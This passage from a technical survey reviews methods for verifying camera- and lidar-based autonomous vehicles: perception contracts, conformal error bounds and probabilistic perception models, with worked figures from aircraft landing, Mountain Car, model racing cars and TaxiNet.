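Both methods take the range of environments as given. Li and colleagues, in the aircraft-landing study whose conformance rates appeared earlier, let the range vary and reverse the order of work. Their algorithm, which they call data- and requirement-guided refinement, first fits a contract that a chosen share of estimates satisfies. The contract's centre comes from regression and its radius from quantile regression, which fits a curve that the chosen share of errors stays below. The algorithm then computes reachable sets and compares them with the safety requirement. If the sets lie partly outside it, the algorithm splits the starting states into smaller boxes, removes environments in which the estimates were poor, and fits a new contract. If a reachable set lies wholly outside, the algorithm reports a counterexample.

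They applied it to two simulated vehicles, an aircraft and a drone. The aircraft descends towards a runway from 2.3 km away and must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes. A network finds key points of the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and direction. The drone flies through a sequence of gates and must stay inside a pipe-shaped region. It estimates its position with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about the position and discards those that don't match the camera image.

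| | Landing aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Estimated from images | Position, yaw, pitch | Position, yaw |
| Environment | Ambient light, sun angle | Ambient light, fog |
| Intended conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Labelled samples | 40,000 | At least 5,756 |
| Rounds of environment refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Measured conformance | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance in simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
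| Flights outside the final environment that broke the requirement | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The aircraft's final environment had an irregular shape. The algorithm removed most settings with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15, where 1.0 is normal. It also removed a patch with nearly normal light and the sun at about 14° to 23° to the runway, because glare from the low sun made the runway too bright for the network to find the key points. At the same sun angles with ambient light of 0.4 to 0.6, the network worked reliably because the sun made up for the dim surroundings. An engineer who varied only the ambient light would have mistaken 0.6 for a firm lower limit.

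When the range of starting heights was widened from 118–122 m to 100–140 m, the algorithm returned a counterexample. All 30 simulated flights from the states it identified broke the requirement. In theory, a counterexample is conclusive only if the contract conforms fully, so the confirmation comes from the simulations.

The sample sizes come from the one-sided form of the inequality behind the SAVER figures. An accuracy of 1% with a risk of 0.1% requires 34,539 samples, which the team rounded up to 40,000. But the inequality applies to a contract fixed before sampling, and here the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples it then uses to check it. This probably makes little difference with so many samples and a simple regression, but a separate test set would remove the doubt.

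The drone result is much weaker. More than a quarter of the samples fell outside the contract, so the substitution argument hardly applies. The particle filter also carries information from earlier images, so the same view in the same light can lead to different estimates, which a contract that depends only on the current state cannot account for. Li and colleagues dealt with this by sampling along the planned path, so the contract provides little information about a drone that has strayed from it. All 20 simulated flights in the final environment started from a box 2 cm on each side and stayed inside the computed reachable sets.

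### Operating design domains for landing

An operating design domain is the range of conditions engineers design a system for. The refinement procedure produces part of one as a by-product, since it ends with a set of environments in which the proof holds. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) makes finding those environments the main goal and replaces the reachable sets with a stability test.

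The test uses a Lyapunov function $V$, a number that measures how far the aircraft is from its planned path and that must keep falling until the aircraft is close enough. With $f$ now standing for the rate at which the state changes, the requirement is

$$\nabla V(x) \cdot f(x, y) \le -0.001 \quad \text{for all } y \in M(x)$$

at every state outside a target region. A contract that meets this and also conforms is a Lyapunov perception contract. For an aircraft pointing in the planned direction, $V$ is half the squared distance from the path in metres, and the target region is $V \le 6.48$, or 3.6 m. The state again has six variables, but here the camera supplies only the three position coordinates, and onboard sensors such as gyroscopes measure the angles. A bounding tool called CROWN checks the condition over a fine grid of states. If it fails anywhere outside the target, the algorithm narrows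 the environment and fits a new contract.

The team tested the method on rendered images with the same ranges of light and sun as in the earlier study, and on Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow cover. The algorithm found a contract and a matching set of conditions for each. The Google Earth images show real airports, but the dimming and snow are computed effects.

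The stability proof covers all future time, but it doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will reach the target region before it lands. The condition guarantees that $V$ falls by at least 0.001 per second. An aircraft 10 m off its path has $V = 50$, and at that rate it would need 12 hours to reach the target region, while the approach takes under four minutes. The aircraft may well converge far sooner. For a single landing, the proof guarantees that $V$ doesn't rise, so the aircraft drifts no further than 10 m from the path.

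These domains also have few dimensions, since the contract studies vary only two environmental settings at a time. By contrast, *LARD 2.0* (2026), a collection of images for developing landing systems, defines its domain by the type of airport and runway, time of day, weather and the geometry of the approach, from 6,000 m to 280 m before the runway threshold. The settings in the contract studies are controls in a simulator or an image editor, so someone would have to relate a limit such as "ambient light above 0.6" to a quantity that an instrument can measure before a pilot or an airline could use it.

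### From an estimate back to the possible states

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) learned the inverse relation, which maps an estimate to a set that should contain the true value. They trained a small neural network to output this set as an ellipsoid. The training penalised ellipsoids that missed the true value. It also penalised volume, because an ellipsoid that filled the room would always contain the true value but wouldn't narrow down where it is.

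They tested it on a real quadcopter that had to land on a pad it could locate only by camera. Most of the perception error came from a delay between the camera and the motion-capture system that tracked the quadcopter. The controller computed the ellipsoid for the pad's position and landed the quadcopter if the ellipsoid fit in a box of 10 by 10 by 5 cm. Otherwise, the quadcopter flew to the edge of the ellipsoid and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials, while a version that relied on its first estimate succeeded in one of ten.

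The network learned from 5,000 samples. On new flights, the ellipsoids missed the true position in 0.19% of cases, based on about 300 measurements. Even with no misses, 300 independent measurements could only show, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate was at most 1%. When Sun and colleagues enlarged the camera's image buffer, which also increased the delay, the miss rate rose in steps from 0.19% to 11.05%, so the contract closely described one camera configuration but did not carry over to others.

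Their paper also proves an upper bound on the miss rate. One term of the bound is $12(L/\alpha)\sqrt{q/N}$, where $q$ is the number of parameters in the network, $N$ is the number of samples, $L$ measures how sensitive the output is to the parameters, and $\alpha$ is a training setting. The network has roughly 10,000 parameters, so with 5,000 samples the term is about 17 times $L/\alpha$. Unless that ratio is below 0.06, the bound exceeds 1 and doesn't limit the miss rate. The evidence for this contract therefore comes from the flight tests. These leave a gap for landing, because the miss rate is an average over all ellipsoids and the quadcopter lands only on small ones. If the misses are concentrated among the small ellipsoids, landings are riskier than the average suggests.

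Miao and colleagues build their correction of the cruise-control system on the same inverse relation. They trained their network on about 5,000 pairs of true state and observation, collected in three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather. They prove that acting on the riskiest possible state preserves safety if the contract conforms and if any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second condition is reasonable for braking, since braking hard enough for a vehicle 10 m ahead is also enough for one 20 m ahead. It is doubtful for steering, because a car at the left edge of its lane has to steer right, and the same command would take a car near the right edge out of the lane.

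On data outside the training set, the true state lay in the predicted set 91.2% of the time. The 45 unsafe scenarios mentioned earlier came from a test of 54, which combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With true positions, the car was safe in all 54. The correction left 12 failures and added an average of 2.8% to the driving time. Miao and colleagues attribute these failures to non-conforming estimates, but nine occurred with one controller, three with another and none with the third, although all three used the same networks and contract. Since about 9% of estimates were non-conforming overall, the successful runs probably contained some too. How well the controller tolerates a bad estimate therefore seems to matter as much as whether one occurs.

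### Proved for the contract, tested on images

The main objection to perception contracts is that the safety proof applies to the vehicle only if the vehicle's perception conforms to the contract, and nobody proves that it does. None of the conformance rates measured over a whole range of states and environments reached 100%.

For the lane-keeping car, the training data already show that the network violates its contracts in 10 of the 40 regions. Even under the relaxed invariant, some images in these regions led to estimates that broke the invariant, and the contracts exclude those estimates. Astorga and colleagues say that the system is unsafe with its current network because, when the car is at the edge of the road and turned away from the lane, perception often fails and the controller drives the car off the road. A safety theorem that assumes the network satisfies its contract therefore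 doesn't apply to this car in those regions.

Astorga and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that a network conforms to its contract, but argue that the contract is still valuable as a testable specification. Without one, an engineer can measure a network's average error but has no criterion for when an error is too large. With one, testers can check whether the error on each labelled image is within the limit. They can use photographs from the field, synthetic images of rare events, and images that an attacker might construct.

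They also argue that such a check reveals more than monitoring whether the vehicle stays safe. In one of their examples, the car is in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road and angled towards the middle lane. The network detects only two lanes and places the car in the left one, so the car keeps its heading instead of steering right. This error breaks the invariant at higher speed but not at low speed, where a monitor that tracks only the car's motion would detect nothing wrong. The contract has to hold for every speed in the model, so the estimate violates it even when the car is driving slowly. The check takes about 0.003 seconds, fast enough to run while the car is moving.

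The reply is sound, but the check needs the true state, which a car on an ordinary road doesn't have. Astorga and colleagues therefore propose monitoring in places with extra sensors, such as an instrumented test track, where the light and traffic may differ from those on the road.

A violated contract is also weaker evidence of a problem than a violated specification usually is, because a simple shape excludes many harmless estimates, as the 16 cm limit showed. The drone completed all 20 test flights safely even though 6.4% of its estimates fell outside the contract. For tests on stored images, engineers could reduce false alarms by skipping the learned formula and using the solver to check whether each estimate preserves the invariant, as Astorga and colleagues did to label their training data. However, the formula runs quickly and people can read it.

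Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the conformance rate as the probability that the system is safe, because they sampled states and environments uniformly. Li and colleagues note that their guarantees are meaningful only if conditions in use follow the same distribution as the samples. Engineers can infer little about a whole run from a per-image rate, so those who want a probability for an entire trajectory have to sample trajectories and set the error limits from them.

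## Conformal error bounds and high-confidence reachable sets

Conformal prediction uses measured errors to compute a bound that holds for the next error with a chosen probability. It can treat a whole run as one measurement, so the probability applies to the entire run. A verifier can then compute reachable sets that contain a new run with, for example, 95% probability.

### The ranking argument

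Suppose an engineer records the largest perception error in each of 19 taxi runs, and the aircraft then makes a 20th run under the same conditions. Each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the largest error overall, so the new run has a 1 in 20 chance of having it. There is therefore a 95% probability that its largest error does not exceed the largest of the 19 recorded errors.

This reasoning assumes only that the 20 errors are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable. The engineer doesn't need to know how the network works or whether its errors follow a bell curve.

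In general, each of $n$ calibration runs receives a score, here its largest error. If the scores in increasing order are $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$ and the permitted risk is $\alpha$, the conformal bound is

$$q = s_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the proof. The new score is at most $s_{(k)}$ exactly when it ranks among the $k$ smallest of all $n+1$ scores. All ranks are equally likely, so this happens with probability $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. Ties can only raise the probability.

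With too few runs, $k$ equals $n+1$. No recorded score has that rank, so the bound is infinite. A finite bound requires

$$n \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha},$$

which comes to 19 runs for a 5% risk, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. Extra runs make the bound less dependent on one freak result. With 19 runs, the worst one sets the limit. With 1,500 runs and the same 5% risk, the limit is the 1,426th smallest score, and the 74 larger ones could be ten times as large without changing it. For the same reason, a conformal bound puts no limit on the error in the remaining 5% of runs.

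### Average coverage and the coverage of one bound

Coverage is the probability that a new run stays within the bound. The 95% is an average over the randomness in both the new run and the calibration runs. Once calibration is finished, the bound is fixed, and its coverage may be above or below 95%.

Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, study how far it can stray. If the scores are independent and come from one continuous distribution, the coverage $C$ of the bound follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for random numbers between 0 and 1:

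$$C \sim \mathrm{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k).$$

For 1,500 runs and a 5% risk, coverage follows a Beta(1426, 75) distribution, with a mean of 95.0% and a standard deviation of 0.56 percentage points. About 48% of calibration sets give a bound with less than 95% coverage, but only about 4% give one with less than 94%. Small calibration sets are far less reliable. In an example by Ramos and colleagues with 30 scores and a 90% target, the probability that coverage falls below 85% is about 0.15, and the probability that it falls below 80% is about 0.04. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes.

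An engineer can add a confidence level to the probability, as in the earlier example of the 66 clean test runs, by choosing a higher-ranked score. To claim 95% coverage with 99% confidence from 1,500 runs, the Beta distribution requires the 1,445th smallest score instead of the 1,426th. Lindemann and colleagues give simpler formulas that avoid the Beta distribution but are more cautious. One of them replaces $1-\alpha$ in the rank by

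$$1-\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2n}},$$

where $\beta$ is the permitted risk of an unlucky calibration set. With $\beta = 0.01$, it leads to the 1,485th smallest score. Another, designed for small $\alpha$, leads to the 1,462nd.

### Why a run counts as one measurement

A network makes 135,000 estimates in 1,500 runs of 90 steps, but their errors should not be treated as separate measurements, because errors within a run are not exchangeable. If a car climbs a hill and its network works worst near the top, the large errors come late in the run, and shuffling the sequence would remove that pattern. A bound calibrated on the early steps would be far too low for the later ones. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) warns that this kind of dependence over time in calibration data can break exchangeability and reduce coverage.

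Whole runs don't have this problem if each starts afresh under the same conditions, because swapping run 3 with run 700 then doesn't change their joint probability, however strongly the errors within each run depend on one another. The perception system may also carry information from one image to the next, as the drone's particle filter did, without affecting the ranking of whole runs.

Some methods calibrate on a single run by adjusting the error bound as new errors come in. According to *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026), these methods guarantee the right coverage only in the long run, not for all steps of a trajectory at once. A reachable-set calculation needs the bound to hold at every step.

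### Three ways to cover a whole run

The most direct approach computes a separate conformal bound for each of the $T$ time steps and allows each a risk of $\alpha/T$. By the union bound, the total risk is then at most $\alpha$. For 90 steps and a total risk of 5%, each bound may fail in only 0.056% of runs, and a finite bound needs at least 1,799 calibration runs. Even with 2,000 runs, the bound at each step is the largest error recorded at that step.

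This approach is wasteful because a bad run often exceeds the limit at several steps in a row, and the union bound counts it every time. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid the repeated counting by giving each run a single score,

$$s = \max_{t} \; w_t \|v_t\|.$$

A conformal bound $q$ on this score means that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, $\|v_t\| \le q/w_t$ holds at all steps simultaneously. Cleaveland and colleagues designed this method for predictions, whose errors usually grow with time. With equal weights, the large late errors would also set the limit for the early steps, so they choose weights that sum to 1 and minimize $q$. They fit the weights on separate runs, because fitting them on the calibration runs would make those runs' scores no longer exchangeable with the new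 run's score.

They compared the two approaches on predicted pedestrian paths (20 steps) and predicted altitudes of a simulated F-16 fighter (25 steps), with a target coverage of 95%. Over 100 random splits of the data, the union bound covered 99.45% of pedestrian trajectories and 99.3% of flights, so its limits were wider than necessary. The weighted bound covered 95.58% and 95.3%. It narrowed the limits more for the pedestrians, probably because very large errors were more common there. The union bound has to allow for the most extreme errors, whereas the weighted bound can ignore the worst 5% of runs.

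Error bounds that vary with time are still wider than necessary when the difficulty of perception depends on location. Two cars that start at different points reach the same hard-to-read stretch of road at different steps, so a time-based bound must be wide at all of those steps, even for a car that is somewhere else. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the state space into regions and gives each its own bound. The total risk in this comparison is 5% over 90 steps.

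| Bound | Scores per run | Risk per score | Fewest calibration runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union over time steps | 90 | 0.056% | 1,799 |
| Time-weighted | 1 | 5% | 19, plus runs for choosing weights |
| Seven regions with equal risk | Up to 7 | 0.714% | 139 through each region, plus runs for choosing regions |

The region-based method also relies on a union bound, but it divides the risk among a few regions instead of dozens of time steps.

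### Sharing the risk among regions

Geng and colleagues later extended the method to regions in several dimensions and to unequal shares of risk. The method has four steps before the safety proof.

1. The engineer records runs under the controller that the vehicle will use, with the true state and the estimate at every step, and divides the runs at random into a region-selection set and a calibration set.
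2. A search over the region-selection runs cuts the state space into boxes $S_1, \dots, S_m$ and gives each box a risk $\alpha_i$, so that the risks add up to $\alpha$.
3. For each box, every calibration run that visits it receives a score, the largest perception error while the run was inside. If the run leaves and comes back, all its visits count.
4. The conformal bound on these scores, with risk $\alpha_i$, becomes the error limit $\eta_i$ for the box.

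Splitting a total risk of 5% equally among seven regions gives each about 0.714%. If all 1,500 calibration runs visit a region, the rank is $\lceil 1501 \times (1 - 0.05/7) \rceil = 1491$, so the limit is the 1,491st smallest of the 1,500 scores. Nine runs had larger errors in that region. By the union bound, the chance that a new run exceeds at least one of the seven limits is at most $7 \times 0.05/7 = 5\%$.

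A region that few runs visit can have an infinite limit. If only 100 runs pass through one of the seven regions, its limit would have to be the 101st smallest of 100 scores, which does not exist. An engineer could avoid this by giving the other 1,400 runs a score of zero. The proof requires only that a run be unlikely to both enter the region and exceed its limit, and a run that stays outside cannot do that. The limit would again be the 1,491st smallest of 1,500 scores, which is the 91st smallest of the 100 errors.

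Ideally, the search would choose the boxes that lead to the smallest reachable sets, but computing those sets for every candidate would take far too long. Geng and colleagues minimise a substitute,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \; \sum_{x_{j,t} \in S_i} \gamma^{t} N_i \, \eta_i,$$

where the inner sum runs over the recorded states in region $i$ and $N_i$ is their number. The factor $N_i$ favours tight limits in places where the vehicle spends much of its time. The factor $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma = 0.9$ in one experiment, gives more weight to early steps, since excess that enters a reachable set early has longer to grow. At step 20, an error limit counts for only 12% of what it would count for at the start.

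A genetic algorithm searches for a good way to divide the state space. It repeatedly keeps the better half of its candidates and replaces the rest with combinations and random variations of those it kept. With 1,000 candidates and 100 generations, it tries about 51,000 divisions. Some will look good only because of chance features of the runs used in the search. If the same runs also set the error bounds, the bounds would be too low for new runs, so the calibration runs must be kept out of the search.

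### Regions without data

Straight cuts through a state space can leave many boxes without data. In the racing experiment of Geng and colleagues, four cuts in one direction and three in the other produced 20 boxes, only nine of which contained data. The search ignores the empty boxes, but verification still requires an error limit everywhere the reachable sets might extend, so the team merges each empty box with the neighbouring region that has the lowest limit.

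This merging need not weaken the guarantee if the engineer settles it before using the calibration runs. If none of 1,000 calibration runs enters a box, the ranking argument shows that a new run is also unlikely to enter it. The limit there is safe to use because visits are rare, although nobody has measured how well perception works in that box. With a different controller, the vehicle might go there regularly, and the calibration would provide no evidence about perception errors there. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) notes that conformal bounds calibrated on one closed loop do not automatically hold for other controllers.

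### From error limits to reachable sets

Let $H(x)$ be the error limit at state $x$, so $H(x) = \eta_i$ throughout region $S_i$. Let $R_0$ contain all the starting states, and let $R_1, \dots, R_T$ be reachable sets that a sound verifier computes on the assumption that the error never exceeds $H(x)$. The theorem of Geng and colleagues is that if

$$P\big(\|v_t\| \le H(x_t) \text{ for all } t \le T\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

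then

$$P\big(x_t \in R_t \text{ for all } t \le T\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The proof applies the substitution argument to each run separately. If every error in a run stays within its limit, the run conforms to the perception model and so stays inside the reachable sets. A run can therefore leave the sets only after an error exceeds its limit, and at most a fraction $\alpha$ of runs contain such an error. If no reachable set contains an unsafe state, the vehicle stays safe for $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

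The verifier treats the error bounds as certain and computes worst-case reachable sets in the usual way, so the risk enters the calculation only once and does not grow from one step to the next.

The theorem's probability covers only the randomness in the new run, while an ordinary conformal bound also averages over calibration sets. An engineer who wants the 95% to hold for the particular limits in use therefore needs the correction for confidence. In the example with seven regions, 99% overall confidence allows each region a 1-in-700 chance of a calibration set that makes its limit too low. Under the Beta distribution, each limit then rises from the 1,491st smallest score to the 1,499th, which is the second largest. Geng and colleagues use the uncorrected limits.

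### Mountain Car

Mountain Car is a standard exercise in which a car too weak to climb a hill directly must first roll back up the opposite slope to gain speed. Geng and colleagues used one network to estimate the car's position from a grey image of 400 by 600 pixels. A second network controls the thrust using this estimate and, as Waite and colleagues explain, the car's true speed. The team simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps with blurred images, unlike those used in training, and kept 2,000 runs for testing. Of the other 2,000, they used 500 to choose regions and 1,500 to calibrate. For the time-based bound, they instead used 50 to 200 of these runs to choose the weights and the rest to calibrate.

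The table gives the results for equal shares of risk, with a target coverage of 95%. The total set size is the sum of the widths of the reachable sets over the 90 steps. The track is 1.8 units long.

| Bound | Total set size | Largest set | Hours | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.845 | 0.456 | 116.4 | 95.1% |
| 3 regions | 6.072 | 0.203 | 100.1 | 95.3% |
| 4 regions | 5.266 | 0.168 | 107.3 | 95.4% |
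| 5 regions | 5.141 | 0.163 | 131.0 | 94.7% |
| 6 regions | 4.933 | 0.154 | 159.3 | 94.7% |
| 7 regions | 4.360 | 0.115 | 256.0 | 95.2% |
| Time-based, 50 runs for weights | 5.698 | 0.210 | 48.5 | 94.8% |
| Time-based, 100 runs | 6.611 | 0.225 | 49.1 | 95.3% |
| Time-based, 150 runs | 6.219 | 0.240 | 48.9 | 95.2% |
| Time-based, 200 runs | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48.4 | 94.2% |

With seven regions, the reachable sets had a total size of 4.360, 21% below the best time-based result of 5.508, but computing them took 256 hours instead of 48. These times appear to be totals for 200 small starting intervals processed in parallel, or about 77 and 15 minutes per interval. With two or three regions, the sets were larger than with the best time-based bound.

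The advantage is real but less certain than the figures suggest. The time-based results ranged from 5.508 to 6.611 and did not improve steadily as more runs went into the weights, so the random division of the data probably affects them considerably. The 7-region result is also the best of 12 region-based results that share the same calibration runs, and the guarantee strictly applies only to regions fixed before calibration. The guarantee in *JEPA-Shield* (2026), a conformal method for planning robot motion, has a similar restriction, since it does not hold for all candidate plans at once. For the 7-region result, the test coverage of 95.2% suggests that choosing the regions after calibration did little harm.

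Geng and colleagues also note that their best bound had higher test coverage than the best time-based one, 95.2% compared with 94.2%. With this many calibration and test runs, measured coverage has a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. All the coverage figures in the table are consistent with a true coverage of 95%.

Earlier experiments by Waite and colleagues on the same car show how much the size of the reachable set depends on where the track is cut into regions. With a single limit for the whole track, the largest reachable set was 0.939 wide, more than half the track. Four equal regions reduced this to 0.230, but five equal regions raised it to 0.520. With seven regions, equal cuts gave 0.203 and the genetic algorithm gave 0.115. These widths are only for starting positions from −0.51 to −0.49, the middle fifth of the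 range from which the calibration runs started. The later figures appear to share this restriction, since the largest sets for two to seven regions have the same widths in both papers.

Unequal shares of risk made little difference for Mountain Car. With seven regions, they changed the total size from 4.360 to 4.362, and the largest improvement, with two regions, was about 4%.

### Lidar racing and the cost of branching

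In the second experiment by Geng and colleagues, a one-tenth-scale model racing car turns a corner between walls. The car uses lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, but the method treats any sensor as a black box. A network and a particle filter estimate how far the car's position and heading deviate from a planned path. The controller steers 15° left or right, depending on the sign of the combined deviation. The team simulated 4,000 runs of 50 steps each and used 1,000 to choose regions, 1,000 to calibrate and 2,000 to test.

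| | Nine regions, unequal risk | Time-based, 200 runs for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Total area of reachable sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Closest distance to a wall | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Hours | 212.5 | 195.5 |
| Test coverage | 97.5% | 94.6% |

The difference in area is only 0.5%. The region-based method has a clearer advantage near the walls, where safety is at stake. With three or more cuts, it always proved a distance of more than 20 cm from the walls, which no time-based bound did. Its coverage was 97.5%, so runs broke the limits about half as often as the 5% target allows. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the union bound over regions, and suggest that optimised weights like those of the time-based method could tighten the limits.

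Most of the computing time in both experiments goes into branching. When a reachable set lies across the border between two regions, different error limits apply to its two parts, and the verifier must analyze each part separately. Either part may split again at a later border, and a set that split in two at every step would become 1,024 branches after ten steps. In Mountain Car, the region borders cause the branching, so the computation takes longer with more regions. The racing car branches mainly because of its controller. Whenever the estimated deviation could be positive or negative, the verifier must account for full steering to both sides. The time-based method also branches this way, so the two methods took similar times on the racing car.

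Verifiers can reduce the number of branches without losing soundness. Waite and colleagues delete a branch if another one contains it completely. With seven regions in Mountain Car, this cut the average time per starting interval from 11,605 to 5,249 seconds without enlarging the sets. A more aggressive version took 3,096 seconds, but the largest set grew from 0.115 to 0.154.

For the racing car, Geng and colleagues limit the number of branches. When the number exceeds the limit, an algorithm groups branches whose centres are close together and encloses each group in one larger set. This over-approximation preserves the guarantee but adds states that the car cannot reach.

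| Maximum number of branches | Total area | Closest distance to a wall | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.885 m² | 8.99 cm | 49.3 |
| 50 | 3.063 m² | 19.92 cm | 73.7 |
| 100 | 2.614 m² | 20.95 cm | 109.4 |
| 200 | 2.478 m² | 20.95 cm | 164.6 |
| 300 | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 212.5 |
| 500 | 2.446 m² | 20.95 cm | 335.8 |

The comparison with the time-based bound used a limit of 300 branches. Raising the limit to 500 reduced the area by 0.010 m², almost as much as the 0.013 m² difference between the two methods. The distance to the wall stopped improving at 100 branches because the car comes closest just after the corner, before most of the branching occurs. An engineer who only needs to show that the car misses the wall could therefore set the limit to 100 and get the same answer in about half the time.

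## Probabilistic perception models built from error counts

A probabilistic perception model includes the frequency of each error, unlike a perception contract or a conformal bound. Developers already collect these frequencies in a confusion matrix, a table of how often a network gives each output for each true state. A program called a model checker can use these frequencies to compute the probability that the vehicle fails.

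### From a confusion matrix to a failure probability

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues applied this idea to TaxiNet, using 11,108 labelled images from Boeing. TaxiNet outputs continuous values, so they sorted positions into five classes, from far left to far right, and headings into three. These are the counts for heading:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Total |
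|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the perception model. If $C(s,\hat s)$ is the number of images with true class $s$ that the network reads as $\hat s$, the model's probability of that reading is

$$\alpha(s,\hat s) = \frac{C(s,\hat s)}{\sum_{s'} C(s,s')}.$$

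The heading of an aircraft that points straight ahead is estimated correctly with probability $4748/7035 = 0.675$. A second table gives the corresponding probabilities for position. At each step, the model draws one estimate from each table, the controller chooses to go straight, left or right, and the aircraft moves to a new pair of position and heading classes.

Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead. The position table gives probabilities of 84.2% for "centre", 14.8% for "right" and 1% for "left". The controller steers straight if both readings are correct, which has probability $0.842 \times 0.675 = 0.568$. It also steers straight if two errors cancel, for example when the aircraft seems to be right of the line but pointing left ($0.148 \times 0.304 = 0.045$). In total, the probability is about 61% that it steers straight, 27% that it turns right and 12%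 that it turns left.

Repeating this calculation for every state produces a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. If the row vector $\pi_t$ lists the probability of each state at step $t$ and the matrix $P$ holds the transition probabilities, then $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t P$. A failed run stays in an error state, so the probability of being in an error state at step $t$ is the probability of having failed by then.

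Păsăreanu and colleagues examined two safety properties: the aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line, which keeps it on the taxiway, and its heading error must not exceed 35°. They plotted the results as curves and published the model's code. Solving the published model for an aircraft that starts centred and straight gives the probabilities below. The guard is an extra check on each image.

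| Failure | Moves | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 3 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Turns too far | 3 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Leaves the taxiway | 29 | 21% | 14% |
| Turns too far | 29 | 26% | 13% |

A run ends at its first failure, so the rates of the two kinds of failure can be added. Within 29 moves, 47% of runs fail without the guard and 27% with it.

These figures are useful for comparing designs, but they are not estimates of how often a real aircraft would fail. The model of the aircraft's motion is very coarse, since a single turn takes a centred aircraft into the next position class, and nobody has shown that it covers the real motion. The figures help compare designs because they reflect how each error affects the aircraft. For example, the network places only 25.4% of the far-left images in the correct class. It places another 36.4% in the near-left class, but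 this confusion is harmless because the controller responds to both classes in the same way.

### A guard that takes another picture

The guard rejects images that the network is likely to misread. Păsăreanu and colleagues built it from a separate set of 5,554 images, using a decision-tree method to find patterns in the network's internal activity that appeared only when the estimate was wrong by more than 1 m or 5°. One pattern combined eight conditions on individual neurons and matched 755 images.

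Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) pass the guard. The network estimates the heading correctly in 76% of these, compared with 70% of all images. By subtraction, it is correct in only 42% of the 1,983 images that the guard rejects, so the guard filters out images that the network is more likely to get wrong.

When an image fails the check, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. The model assumes that every new picture has the same 17.9% chance of failing, whatever happened to the previous one, so the probability of ten failures in a row is $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million.

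Taking another picture adds no time in the model, so the pass rate has almost no effect on the failure probabilities. The improvement comes from the better confusion matrix, which Păsăreanu and colleagues recomputed from the images that pass.

### Why point estimates are not sound

Each probability in the model is a point estimate from a sample. If the true chance of a harmful misreading is higher than the estimate, the computed failure probability can be too low. Only 398 of the images show an aircraft far to the left, where the next mistake may take it off the taxiway. The 25.4% measured on those images has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points, even if the images are independent.

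A count of zero causes a bigger problem, because the model checker treats the event as impossible. The network never classified a left heading as right in 2,101 images, but the true probability could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. If this error occurred while the aircraft was centred, the controller would turn it further left and break the heading limit, but the model leaves out this direct route to failure.

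Păsăreanu and colleagues responded by using a tool called FACT to compute confidence intervals for the failure probability itself, at levels from 95% to 99%. FACT could not go beyond three moves within a two-hour limit, whereas the ordinary model checker handled 29 moves in under 0.1 seconds. Even to reach three moves, they had to leave out every transition with a count of zero. In a smaller case that they could compute both ways, including those transitions raised the time from 6 to 141 seconds and barely changed the interval.

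Confidence intervals also don't account for variation within a class. Each class covers a range of true positions, and the table gives only the network's average performance over that range. The network may do much worse at one end of the range than at the other, and more data would only make the estimate of the average more precise.

### Interval MDPs

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov chain in which some states allow a choice between several moves, with no probabilities assigned to the options. Verifiers use these choices when the exact motion is unknown, for example when a car in one distance class could end up in either of two others. In an interval MDP, the transition probabilities are also uncertain, and each is known only to lie within an interval. The model checker then computes the lowest and highest probability of safety over all choices and all values in the intervals.

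*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses interval MDPs to model an emergency braking system. A car approaches a stationary obstacle, and a detector reports at each time step whether it sees the obstacle. If it does, the car brakes fully, lightly or not at all, depending on speed and distance. Otherwise the car does not brake. The car must always stay more than 5 m from the obstacle. The paper builds the perception model in three steps.

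1. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
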